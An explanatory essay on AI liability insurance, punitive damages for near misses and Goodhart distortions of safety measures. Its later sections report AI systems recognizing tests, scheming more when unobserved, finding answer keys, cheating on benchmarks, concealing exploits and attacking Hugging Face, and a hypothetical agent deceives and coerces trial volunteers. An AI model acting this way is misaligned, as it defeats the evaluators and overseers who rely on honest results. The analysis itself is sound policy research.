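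A law that requires AI developers to buy insurance cannot force insurers to sell it. If no insurer offered the required cover, the law would in effect ban the development of advanced AI, whether or not the risk justified a ban. To avoid this, the government would have to set the required amount low enough for insurers to offer it, or provide the cover itself.

A low policy limit would weaken the insurer's interest in preventing the worst disasters. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million. One safeguard would halve a 1% annual chance of a $500 million accident, and another would halve a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The first would save the insurer an expected $2.5 million a year and the second only $250,000, so the insurer would prefer that its customer adopt the first. The public would gain an expected $500 million a year from the second, 200 times as much as from the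 first. A causal model built to protect the insurer's $500 million could therefore be excellent for that purpose and still cover the worst disasters poorly. A government fee for losses above the limit could correct this if the fee fell when developers adopted the second safeguard. Trout has proposed setting such a fee by surveying experts.

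## Charging in advance for a loss nobody could collect

Suppose a law required every AI developer to buy $1 quadrillion of insurance against human extinction. Extinction would leave no claimant or insurer, so the expected loss on the policy is zero however likely extinction is. The insurer would also need no reserve, so it would add no risk load to the premium. Competition would push the premium down to little more than the cost of the paperwork, and the developer would have no more reason to be careful than before.

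Extinction is the most extreme case of the judgment-proof problem because nobody could enforce liability for it. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Any charge for extinction risk must therefore be collected before extinction happens. Nate Soares would have developers pay everyone now, whereas Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil would charge them after a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

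### Paying everyone at risk

Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI developers owe everyone on Earth a payment for exposing them to the risk of death, an idea he calls *apocalypse insurance*. He compares developers to airlines. A plane that flies over a house exposes the people inside to a tiny risk of death, and in principle the airline could pay them a small sum to accept it. Paying would give the airline a reason to fly safer planes. An AI developer's payment would rise with the danger, so a reckless developer could not afford to continue.

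One reader of the proposal estimated the cost in three steps:

1. Value the world at 20 times its annual output. With output of about $100 trillion a year, that makes $2 quadrillion.
2. Multiply by the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The reader used 0.38%, an estimate by skilled forecasters, which gives an expected loss of $7.6 trillion.
3. Divide by 77 equal yearly payments. The industry would owe about $100 billion a year.

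At 3%, a figure from AI experts, the charge would be about $780 billion a year. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a report that large US technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI this year. The industry could probably pay the lower charge, but the higher one would exceed its current investment.

The timing of the risk matters as much as its size. Equal payments are appropriate only if the danger is the same every year until 2100. If the whole 0.38% risk fell within the next ten years, developers would owe $760 billion a year during that time, nearly as much as they would owe each year for a 3% risk spread over 77 years.

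$100 billion a year, shared equally among 8.2 billion people, is about $12 each. Many people might accept that for a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, but others would refuse, and Soares's argument depends on consent. Another reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but would refuse any amount if already worth $50 million. If everyone at risk has to agree, one such person can block the industry. A government could avoid this by setting the price, but people would then be receiving tax proceeds rather than making a trade.

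Critics also objected that a payment made before any loss is not insurance. The difference affects how accurate the price is likely to be. An ordinary insurer that underestimates a risk eventually loses money, so it has a reason to estimate carefully. Nobody would lose money by setting the extinction charge too low, and developers would press for a low charge.

A developer might also offer to pay with wealth it does not have yet. Soares would allow this to some extent, since advanced AI could be enormously valuable. But suppose a developer had planned to keep 10% of the universe's resources and give humanity the other 90%. It could settle its bill by promising humanity 91%. One percent of the universe would be worth far more than $100 billion, yet nobody would receive anything today and the developer could carry on as before. Accepting only cash would prevent this, but it could stop a project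 with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it vastly better.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people sympathetic to Soares's libertarian starting point. They pointed out that the charge punishes people for expected harm before they have caused it. Somebody has to decide how much harm to expect, and a lawmaker with that power could use it against any activity they disliked.

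Soares agreed that the proposal leaves a lot unspecified. He was defending the principle that exposing people to a risk one cannot pay for is an indirect form of theft, and that when the risk is everyone's death, payment has to be made in advance. The principle is persuasive, but it doesn't determine what premium to charge. Soares does not expect any government to adopt the scheme and favors an international halt to advanced AI development instead.

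### What extinction would cost

Pricing humanity at twenty years of world output is convenient but has little other justification. It values the world as an investor might value a company, at a multiple of its earnings. The reader who used this figure called it a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of people's lives.

Regulators put a price on lives with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The website Extinction Bounties lists the values that US agencies use, from about $10 million at the Environmental Protection Agency to $13.7 million at the Department of Transportation. It multiplies $10 million by 8.2 billion people to get $82 quadrillion.

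The multiplication applies the method far beyond the small risks it was designed for. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may not be able to pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The $10 million also reflects American incomes. If the value of a life fell in proportion to income, the world average would be about $1.4 million, though many people would object to a charge that values poorer people's lives less.

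| Value placed on extinction | Total | Yearly charge at 0.38% by 2100 | Yearly charge at 3% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of world output | $2 quadrillion | $100 billion | $780 billion |
| $1.4 million per living person | $11 quadrillion | $570 billion | $4.5 trillion |
| $10 million per living person | $82 quadrillion | $4 trillion | $32 trillion |

The charge is eight times as high with the higher probability as with the lower one, and 41 times as high with the last valuation as with the first. In this case, the choice of valuation matters more than the disagreement between forecasters.

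All three totals leave out people not yet born. Soares would multiply the risk by the value of everything humanity could do with the resources of the reachable universe. That value has no market price, and any serious attempt to include it would make the other rows of the table look negligible.

Extinction Bounties concludes that sums like these are too large to charge anyone, and argues that much smaller fines would deter people. A talented researcher who faced a $1 million fine for every day of work on advanced AI, it argues, would choose another career. That seems right if the aim is to stop the work altogether. But a premium is supposed to let careful developers continue while making carelessness expensive, so careless developers have to pay more than careful ones, by more than the cost of taking care.

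### Hanson's charge for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about extinction than Soares and doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of its probability. In *Foom Liability*, he looks for a rule that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and cost little if it is low.

"Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. So many things would have to go wrong that Hanson expects many near misses for every complete disaster. For example, an AI might get caught trying to deceive its owners, or escape but lack the abilities to do much damage. If developers had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, their efforts to avoid them would also make the full disaster less likely.

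Hanson proposes this formula:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

*D* is the damages the developer owes, and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed amount above zero, so that even a harmless near miss costs something. *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of the following conditions that helped cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
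- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3. If four conditions contributed, the developer owes

($1 million + $10 million) × 3⁴ = $891 million

With five conditions, the damages are about $2.67 billion. One disputed condition therefore changes the damages by about $1.8 billion, roughly 180 times the harm to the victims. Both sides would have reason to spend heavily on arguing over whether the AI's values had changed "greatly" or whether its misleading answer was intentional.

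The choice of *F* has an even larger effect. With four conditions, the damages are $176 million if *F* is 2 and $110 billion if *F* is 10. Hanson leaves *M* and *F* for people to argue over once they agree on the general approach.

Some of the conditions have also become less informative, because many ordinary AI products now act as agents and do a wide range of tasks. If both features contributed to an $800 refund error, a court applying the formula literally would award about $9 million. Hanson intends the rule only for "certain AI-mediated harms", so a law would need to specify which ones.

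Hanson would make this liability strict, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because courts have little basis for judging how much care is enough. Developers would have to carry insurance so they could pay. In a note added in 2024, he suggests that most of the extra money should go to a much wider group than the victims. This seems sensible, since someone who could collect $891 million for a $10 million loss might be tempted to provoke an accident.

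In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil considers the formula arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, although fighting for control is surely more alarming than being able to do many tasks, and it treats each condition as either present or absent. A court would still need discretion to decide whether an AI that helped write its own training code was "self-improving".

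### Weil's punitive damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages to charge a developer for the disaster it risked. Courts award these damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would have them cover the risk of harms that nobody could compensate in practice, including extinction and disasters that would bankrupt the developer and exceed its insurance. In the AXRP interview, he puts the largest available policies at around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each.

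In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but an AI willing to deceive people for a drug trial might have done something far worse with a more ambitious goal.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each plaintiff would receive:

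*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *S* is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, in dollars. (In Hanson's formula, *N* is a count of conditions.)
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss.
- *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- *E*ₚ is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
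- *E*ₐ is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

The elasticity measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Weil (2024) gives numbers for the drug trial in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Each of 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so *N* is $2 billion. If all the injuries have the same elasticity, each participant receives a hundredth of *N*, or $20 million, in addition to the $100,000.

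The elasticities matter when the same system causes different kinds of harm. Suppose it also made careless billing errors that cost other people $10 million. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1 and precautions against billing errors have one of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The trial participants as a group would receive

$2 billion × ($10 million / $20 million) × (1 / 0.6) ≈ $1.67 billion

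The victims of the billing errors would receive the remaining $333 million. A developer deciding where to spend its safety budget would therefore save much more by preventing deception than by preventing billing errors. If the two groups had suffered unequal losses, the court would have to weight the average elasticity by those losses for the awards to add up to *N*.

A more serious complication with the formula is that Weil defines *C*ₜ as the harm the developer should have *expected*, but his example uses the $10 million of harm that actually happened, and he suggests that courts estimate *C*ₜ this way. Suppose the AI's deception had only a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a lawsuit like this one. A developer that would owe $2 billion after the lawsuit, and nothing otherwise, expects to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the harm it risked.

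Using the expected harm corrects this. The expected compensable harm is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million, which raises the punitive damages to $20 billion. On average the developer then pays the full $2 billion. Extinction Bounties cites the same principle from Hanson's work on fines, that a fine should equal the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. But $20 billion is twice the largest policy that Weil thinks is available. As near misses become rarer, the punitive damages for each one have to rise, until they are too large to collect.

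### Estimating the disaster that did not happen

Weil suggests using tests of AI systems to estimate *N*. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it is able to, and another the chance that it would if it could. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system could help release a dangerous pathogen and a 1% chance that it would do so if able. If the resulting disaster would cost $1 trillion, this adds $1 billion to *N*. The total across the tested possibilities is a lower bound, because the tests cannot cover disasters that nobody has thought of.

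The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system. The accident shows that the system was probably more dangerous than its developer believed. But it makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the developer will presumably withdraw it. Weil would let experts use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but would not have them raise their probability estimates just because it happened.

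If the disaster is extinction, *N* also depends on the dollar value placed on humanity. For a 1 in a million chance of extinction, *N* is $2 billion if humanity is valued at 20 years of world output, and $82 billion if it is valued at $10 million per person. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a developer with the same chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion, and calls this a bad bet for the world. If the only benefit counted is the developer's expected gain of $50 billion, he is right at the higher valuation, but at the lower one the gain is 25 times the expected loss.

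Weil acknowledges that *N* is very hard to estimate but argues that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator must make one before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study a real failure. He also argues that juries don't need to be precise, as long as their errors are not systematically too high or too low.

That last argument works only if developers can pay the awards that are too high. Suppose the right award is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion, which average $2 billion. A developer that can pay at most $2 billion would expect to pay only $1.1 billion, because it would pay the low award in full but go bankrupt before paying all of the high one. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

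Weil's scheme also depends on near misses happening. He concedes that it would do little to restrain developers who are confident that a system will either work safely or cause a catastrophe, with little chance of anything in between, though he doubts that this is likely. He also accepts, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making catastrophe much less likely.

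### The constitutional obstacle

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove either in an AI case and would drop the requirement, a change that state courts or a legislature could make. Ramakrishnan thinks current law leaves more room for punitive damages. He argues that a developer would expose itself to them if it defended releasing a dangerous system by saying it could not reduce the danger. Even so, a court that punished recklessness would not necessarily set the amount equal to *N*.

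The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution is harder to get around, because a statute cannot override it. It limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's drug trial is 200 to 1. If a court capped it at 9 to 1, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $90 million, less than 5% of the harm the developer risked.

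Weil notes that some precedents do allow high ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. That reasoning is close to Weil's, but the potential harm in that case was a few million dollars to an identifiable company. Under Weil's proposal, a court would have to consider a loss of trillions or quadrillions of dollars to everyone.

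Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds the practical objections that suitable near misses may be hard to find and that courts' estimates are likely to vary widely. A developer facing such an unpredictable charge might get a better return from spending on good lawyers than on safety research.

The scheme also conflicts with efforts to make AI liability insurable. Trout and colleagues suggest limiting or barring punitive damages for this purpose, although they acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether the public would benefit. Some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct. Weil wants developers to carry insurance, but unless those states change this rule, the policies would exclude the punitive damages meant to cover catastrophe.

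### What lawmakers have proposed

Weil's paper is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 under a new title, but American lawmakers have been considering more conventional kinds of liability. Their interest grew after experimental OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Law360, 2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

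A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, comes closest to addressing catastrophe. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable if their AI kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. An accident that killed 20 people and nearly killed millions would fall below the threshold. The bill's summary includes no charge for such a near miss, so the bill would make it easier for survivors of a catastrophe to sue, but developers would still pay nothing for risking extinction.

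Strict liability alone may not do much even about disasters that people survive. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a choice of three safety programs to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns follow from those numbers.

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
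| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

With only $5 billion to lose, the developer chooses the basic program under strict liability, although the comprehensive one is best for everyone together.

Ramakrishnan is right, up to a point, that negligence liability works better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care may owe nothing. If courts reliably treated the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. But if they demanded the comprehensive program, the developer would still choose the basic one, at an expected cost of $60 million, over spending $200 million. Only a charge for the full expected harm would make the comprehensive program the cheapest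 choice.

Strict liability may also not cover the kind of damage that near misses do. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that courts should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, like blasting with dynamite, but notes that they have traditionally reserved this category for activities that risk physical injury or property damage. The Hugging Face attackers mostly took answers to a test. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed against OpenAI over the attack, seeks those remedies rather than punitive damages for a larger disaster that might have happened.

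Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would duplicate insurance that many potential victims already have. If the extra insurance cost more than the safety benefit was worth, the people the law was meant to protect would be worse off. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries, since no potential victim has insurance against extinction.

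### Which numbers each scheme needs

| | Soares | Hanson | Weil |
|---|---|---|---|
| When developers pay | Before any accident | After a near miss | After a near miss |
| Probability needed | Extinction, for each developer | None stated | Uninsurable disaster, for one system |
| Size of loss needed | Price of everyone's life | Actual harm only | Cost of the disaster risked |
| Other numbers needed | What people would accept | *M*, *F* and the number of conditions | Expected compensable harm and the elasticities |

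Hanson's formula needs the least information in each lawsuit, but a legislature can't choose *M* and *F* sensibly without some view of the risk. In the example with four conditions, the developer pays $881 million more than the victims lost. That extra charge is right if extinction costs $2 quadrillion and has a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million, or if it costs $82 quadrillion and has a probability of about 1 in 93 million. People who disagree about the danger would therefore disagree about *F*, though they would have to settle the argument only once rather than in every lawsuit.

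Weil's formula adjusts the charge to the system that failed, which should reward careful developers more accurately. But to apply it, a court needs a probability, a value for the disaster and elasticities that nobody has yet measured. A legislature could combine the two approaches by writing a formula with inputs that are easier to estimate. Weil would welcome such a formula but does not think researchers know enough to design it yet.

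Weil prefers these lawsuits to a tax because two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Trout would nevertheless charge developers in advance, through a compulsory government fee for each training run, which he describes as in effect a tax on the risk. Experts would estimate the danger, and the fee would depend on how much computing power the developer used. Developers would owe it whether or not a near miss ever happened. But if the fee depended on computing power alone, it would give developers no reason to take more care, which was also the flaw in the old nuclear fee.

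## How risk measures are distorted once premiums depend on them

To reward developers for taking care, an insurer has to base the premium on something it can observe, such as test scores, reported incidents or answers to a questionnaire. A developer can then lower its premium by improving those results without improving the system itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people are rewarded for improving it.

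### Passing the test instead of removing the hazard

Suppose a hazard in an AI system creates a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion insured loss. The expected loss is $20 million a year, and the insurer takes that amount off the premium if the system passes a test for the hazard. The developer can spend $10 million a year removing the hazard or $1 million a year training the system to pass the test.

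| | Remove the hazard | Only pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Reduction in premium | $20 million | $20 million |
| Developer's net gain | $10 million | $19 million |
| Reduction in expected losses | $20 million | None |

The developer gains an extra $9 million by leaving the hazard in place, and the insurer collects $20 million a year less than it needs.

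An insurer that suspects developers of training their systems just to pass the test can offer a smaller discount, but that mainly discourages honest developers. If half the systems that pass still have the hazard, the average expected loss among them is $10 million, so the insurer can afford a discount of only $10 million. Removing the hazard then costs as much as it saves, while training for the test still earns $9 million. If any more developers cheat, the discount shrinks further and removing the hazard loses money.

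### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together. Only one requires anyone to game the measure.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because every measure contains some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raised them. If developers' true safety and the error in a safety test both follow bell curves of the same width, a developer that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points safer than average. An insurer that knows this can halve the discount. The correction is much harder if the test occasionally makes enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors have a heavy enough tail, higher scores at the very top go with *worse* true results. An insurer could then give its lowest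 rate to some of the riskiest developers it covers.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a measure reaches values at which its usual relationship to the outcome it predicts no longer holds. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 1% of its tasks and human reviewers catch 95% of the mistakes, so 0.05% of tasks cause harm. A better agent makes mistakes in only 0.2% of tasks, but its customers stop reviewing its work, so all of those mistakes cause harm and the rate of harm is four times as high. An insurer whose data came from weaker agents, for which higher accuracy meant fewer claims, would have lowered the premium.

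In *causal* Goodhart, the insurer's own intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the risk. An insurer might notice that developers with large safety teams have fewer losses and require every customer to have a large team. But if cautious managers explain both the large teams and the low losses, hiring more people at a reckless company may achieve little.

*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when someone with different goals responds to the measure, like the developer that trains its system to pass the test. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Similarly, if an insurer gave a discount for every security flaw a developer found and fixed, programmers might add easy flaws to fix later.

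An insurer can reduce ordinary measurement error by running more tests, but more of the same tests won't correct the distortion when a developer has trained its system on them.

### Counting incidents

Past losses are the most natural basis for a premium, but the number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents a year and detects and reports 18, while another has 60 and detects and reports 6. If premiums were proportional to reported incidents, the second developer would pay a third as much as the first despite having three times as many incidents.

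Developers may also prevent the visible warning incidents without making a disaster less likely. Weil concedes that his proposal for punitive damages has "a potential Goodhart problem" because liability could give AI companies strong incentives to do this. To address it, he would give heavy weight to the elasticities in his formula, which link each kind of injury to the catastrophic risk.

In the clinical trial example, elasticities of 1 for deception and 0.2 for billing errors gave the deceived participants about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion in punitive damages. Suppose the cheapest way to prevent those injuries is a filter that blocks deceptive messages but does not change the system's tendency to deceive, so the elasticity for deception is only 0.05. The participants' share then falls to $400 million, and the developer has much less reason to install the filter, as Weil intends.

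But the formula only divides up a fixed total, so the other $1.6 billion goes to the victims of billing errors. The developer now has a strong reason to prevent billing errors, which also have little to do with catastrophe. If deception were the only injury, the weighting would have no effect. A court could shrink the total when the elasticities are low, which would fit Weil's description of damages as available only to the extent that preventing the injury also reduces the uninsurable risk. Smaller damages would remove the reward for the filter, but the developer would then pay for only a small part of that risk. And if the filter worked so well that nobody sued, a court would have no case in which to apply the weighting.

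### What safety tests measure

An insurer can test an AI system instead of waiting for it to cause incidents. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores in pricing to replace some of the missing claims data. The risk models of Murray and colleagues also use test scores, so a misleading score would distort their loss estimates.

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a system is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 ability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models and compared that score with the models' results on safety tests. The capability score had a correlation of 0.79 with results on MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers have used as evidence of alignment with human preferences. That is higher than the average correlation of 0.68 that tests openly about capability had with one another. If premiums depended on such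 a safety test, a developer could earn a discount by training a larger model. The discount might be fair for cover against ordinary mistakes, since more capable models make fewer of them, but a more capable model could also do more damage if a criminal used it.

Subtracting capability from every safety score would not solve the problem, because the relationship between the two varies by test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models released in 2024 and 2025. Those with more academic knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding that misconduct was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 in an expanded group of 40, though the difference could be due to chance.

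Wang and colleagues also found that the scoring rule of one test, R-Judge, rewards a useless strategy. The test asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe, and grades it with a measure called F1. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A model that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could at least partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. An insurer that gave discounts for high F1 scores would therefore reward developers for making their models label everything unsafe.

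A different test, AgentHarm, gives a model credit for not completing harmful tasks, whether it refuses or fails. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18, but it recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. The two tests measure different things, so the disagreement does not show that either is invalid, but the choice of test can determine which developer gets the discount.

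Developers can appear safer by choosing which test results to show, because tests meant to measure the same thing can disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests of the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. If five tests are unrelated, an average developer that reports only its best result will typically appear safer than about 88% of developers do on any one test.

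### Systems that recognize tests or exploit the scoring

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest.

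That experiment measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found signs of test recognition inside a model in about 26% of problems from one coding test and 16% of cases in a test of destructive behavior, but in under 1% of real conversations. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

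The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test, so an insurer relying on that evaluator would have no score to use.

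Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the possible size of the error with a hypothetical model that schemes against its users in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. If an insurer's losses were proportional to scheming, a premium based on the test result would cover only a fifth of the expected loss.

They also prove that an average score cannot reveal such a gap. Suppose half the cases look like tests and half look like ordinary use. A model that always behaves well in the first half and never in the second has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both halves. Adding more cases would make the averages more precise, but they still wouldn't distinguish the two models.

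Some systems cheat even when their developer does not want them to. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on building prediction models from data with deliberate shortcuts. In one task, the same customers or devices appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up a typical answer for each instead of learning to predict it. The shortcut raised the public test score but was useless on a hidden test. Each agent attempted 180 tasks, and the researchers' AI judges classified 57% of the attempts as cheating. An explicit warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60% to 54%.

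METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scoring worked. An insurer therefore can't rely on a developer's honesty alone, because the system itself may be gaming the test.

Cheating can make a measure of capability almost meaningless. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model becomes unlikely to complete it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested, it exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. eWeek (2026) reports that METR's estimate for the model was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270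 hours if it counted as success. A premium proportional to the estimate would be more than 23 times higher under the second scoring rule.

When a higher capability score means a higher premium, the developer has a reason to seek a low score. It can remove the system's tools, allow too little time for the test or train the system to fail. An insurer that sees a poor result has to work out whether the system cannot do the task or the test understated what it can do.

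### Computing power, questionnaires and certificates

The computing power used in training is harder to fake than a test score, because it leaves records such as electricity bills and chip purchases. But like reactor power in the old nuclear fee, it does not reflect how careful the developer is. It may also become a poor measure of danger as developers get more capability from less computing power.

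A fee that rises steeply with computing power would also reward developers for splitting up their work. Suppose a training run of 10 units incurs a $100 million fee and a run of 1 unit incurs a $1 million fee. A developer that could divide the larger run among ten subsidiaries would pay only $10 million. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, analyzes how businesses that operate AI agents could similarly spread risky actions over several accounts or companies. Chen proposes adding up everything under common control before calculating the charge, which works only if the insurer can find out who controls each account or company.

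A discount for safety scores can offset a fee on computing power. In Ren and colleagues' data, MT-Bench scores correlated with training compute at 0.80. An insurer that used both measures would often raise a developer's premium for training a larger model and then lower it because the larger model scored better.

Questionnaires cover some things that tests miss, such as who can shut down a system and whether anybody reads its logs. But applicants can easily give answers that make them look safer than they are. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so the gap only suggests that underwriters overestimate how well their customers manage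 AI risk.

Cyber insurance offers better evidence. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that reported using automated techniques to lock down their computers' settings were less than a fifth as likely to suffer a successful attack as those that did not, so the answers were informative. Many insurers had also made multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cover. It was associated with only about a 30% reduction in the likelihood of a successful attack, and only when companies used it everywhere that mattered. A yes-or-no question about multifactor authentication would not have shown whether they did. These are correlations, so some of the difference may come from well-run companies doing many things right.

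Customers can also give wrong answers. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multifactor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. This protected Travelers, but it came too late to prevent the attack. Canceling an AI developer's liability policy could also leave victims without compensation.

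A certificate replaces the customer's own answers with an outside judgment. AIUC, a specialist insurer, developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines an audit of a company's safeguards with technical tests. A certificate could save every insurer from repeating the same inspection, but it also creates a pass mark that developers gain little by exceeding. AIUC has conflicting incentives, since a lax standard could lead to losses on its insurance but a strict one could drive away customers.

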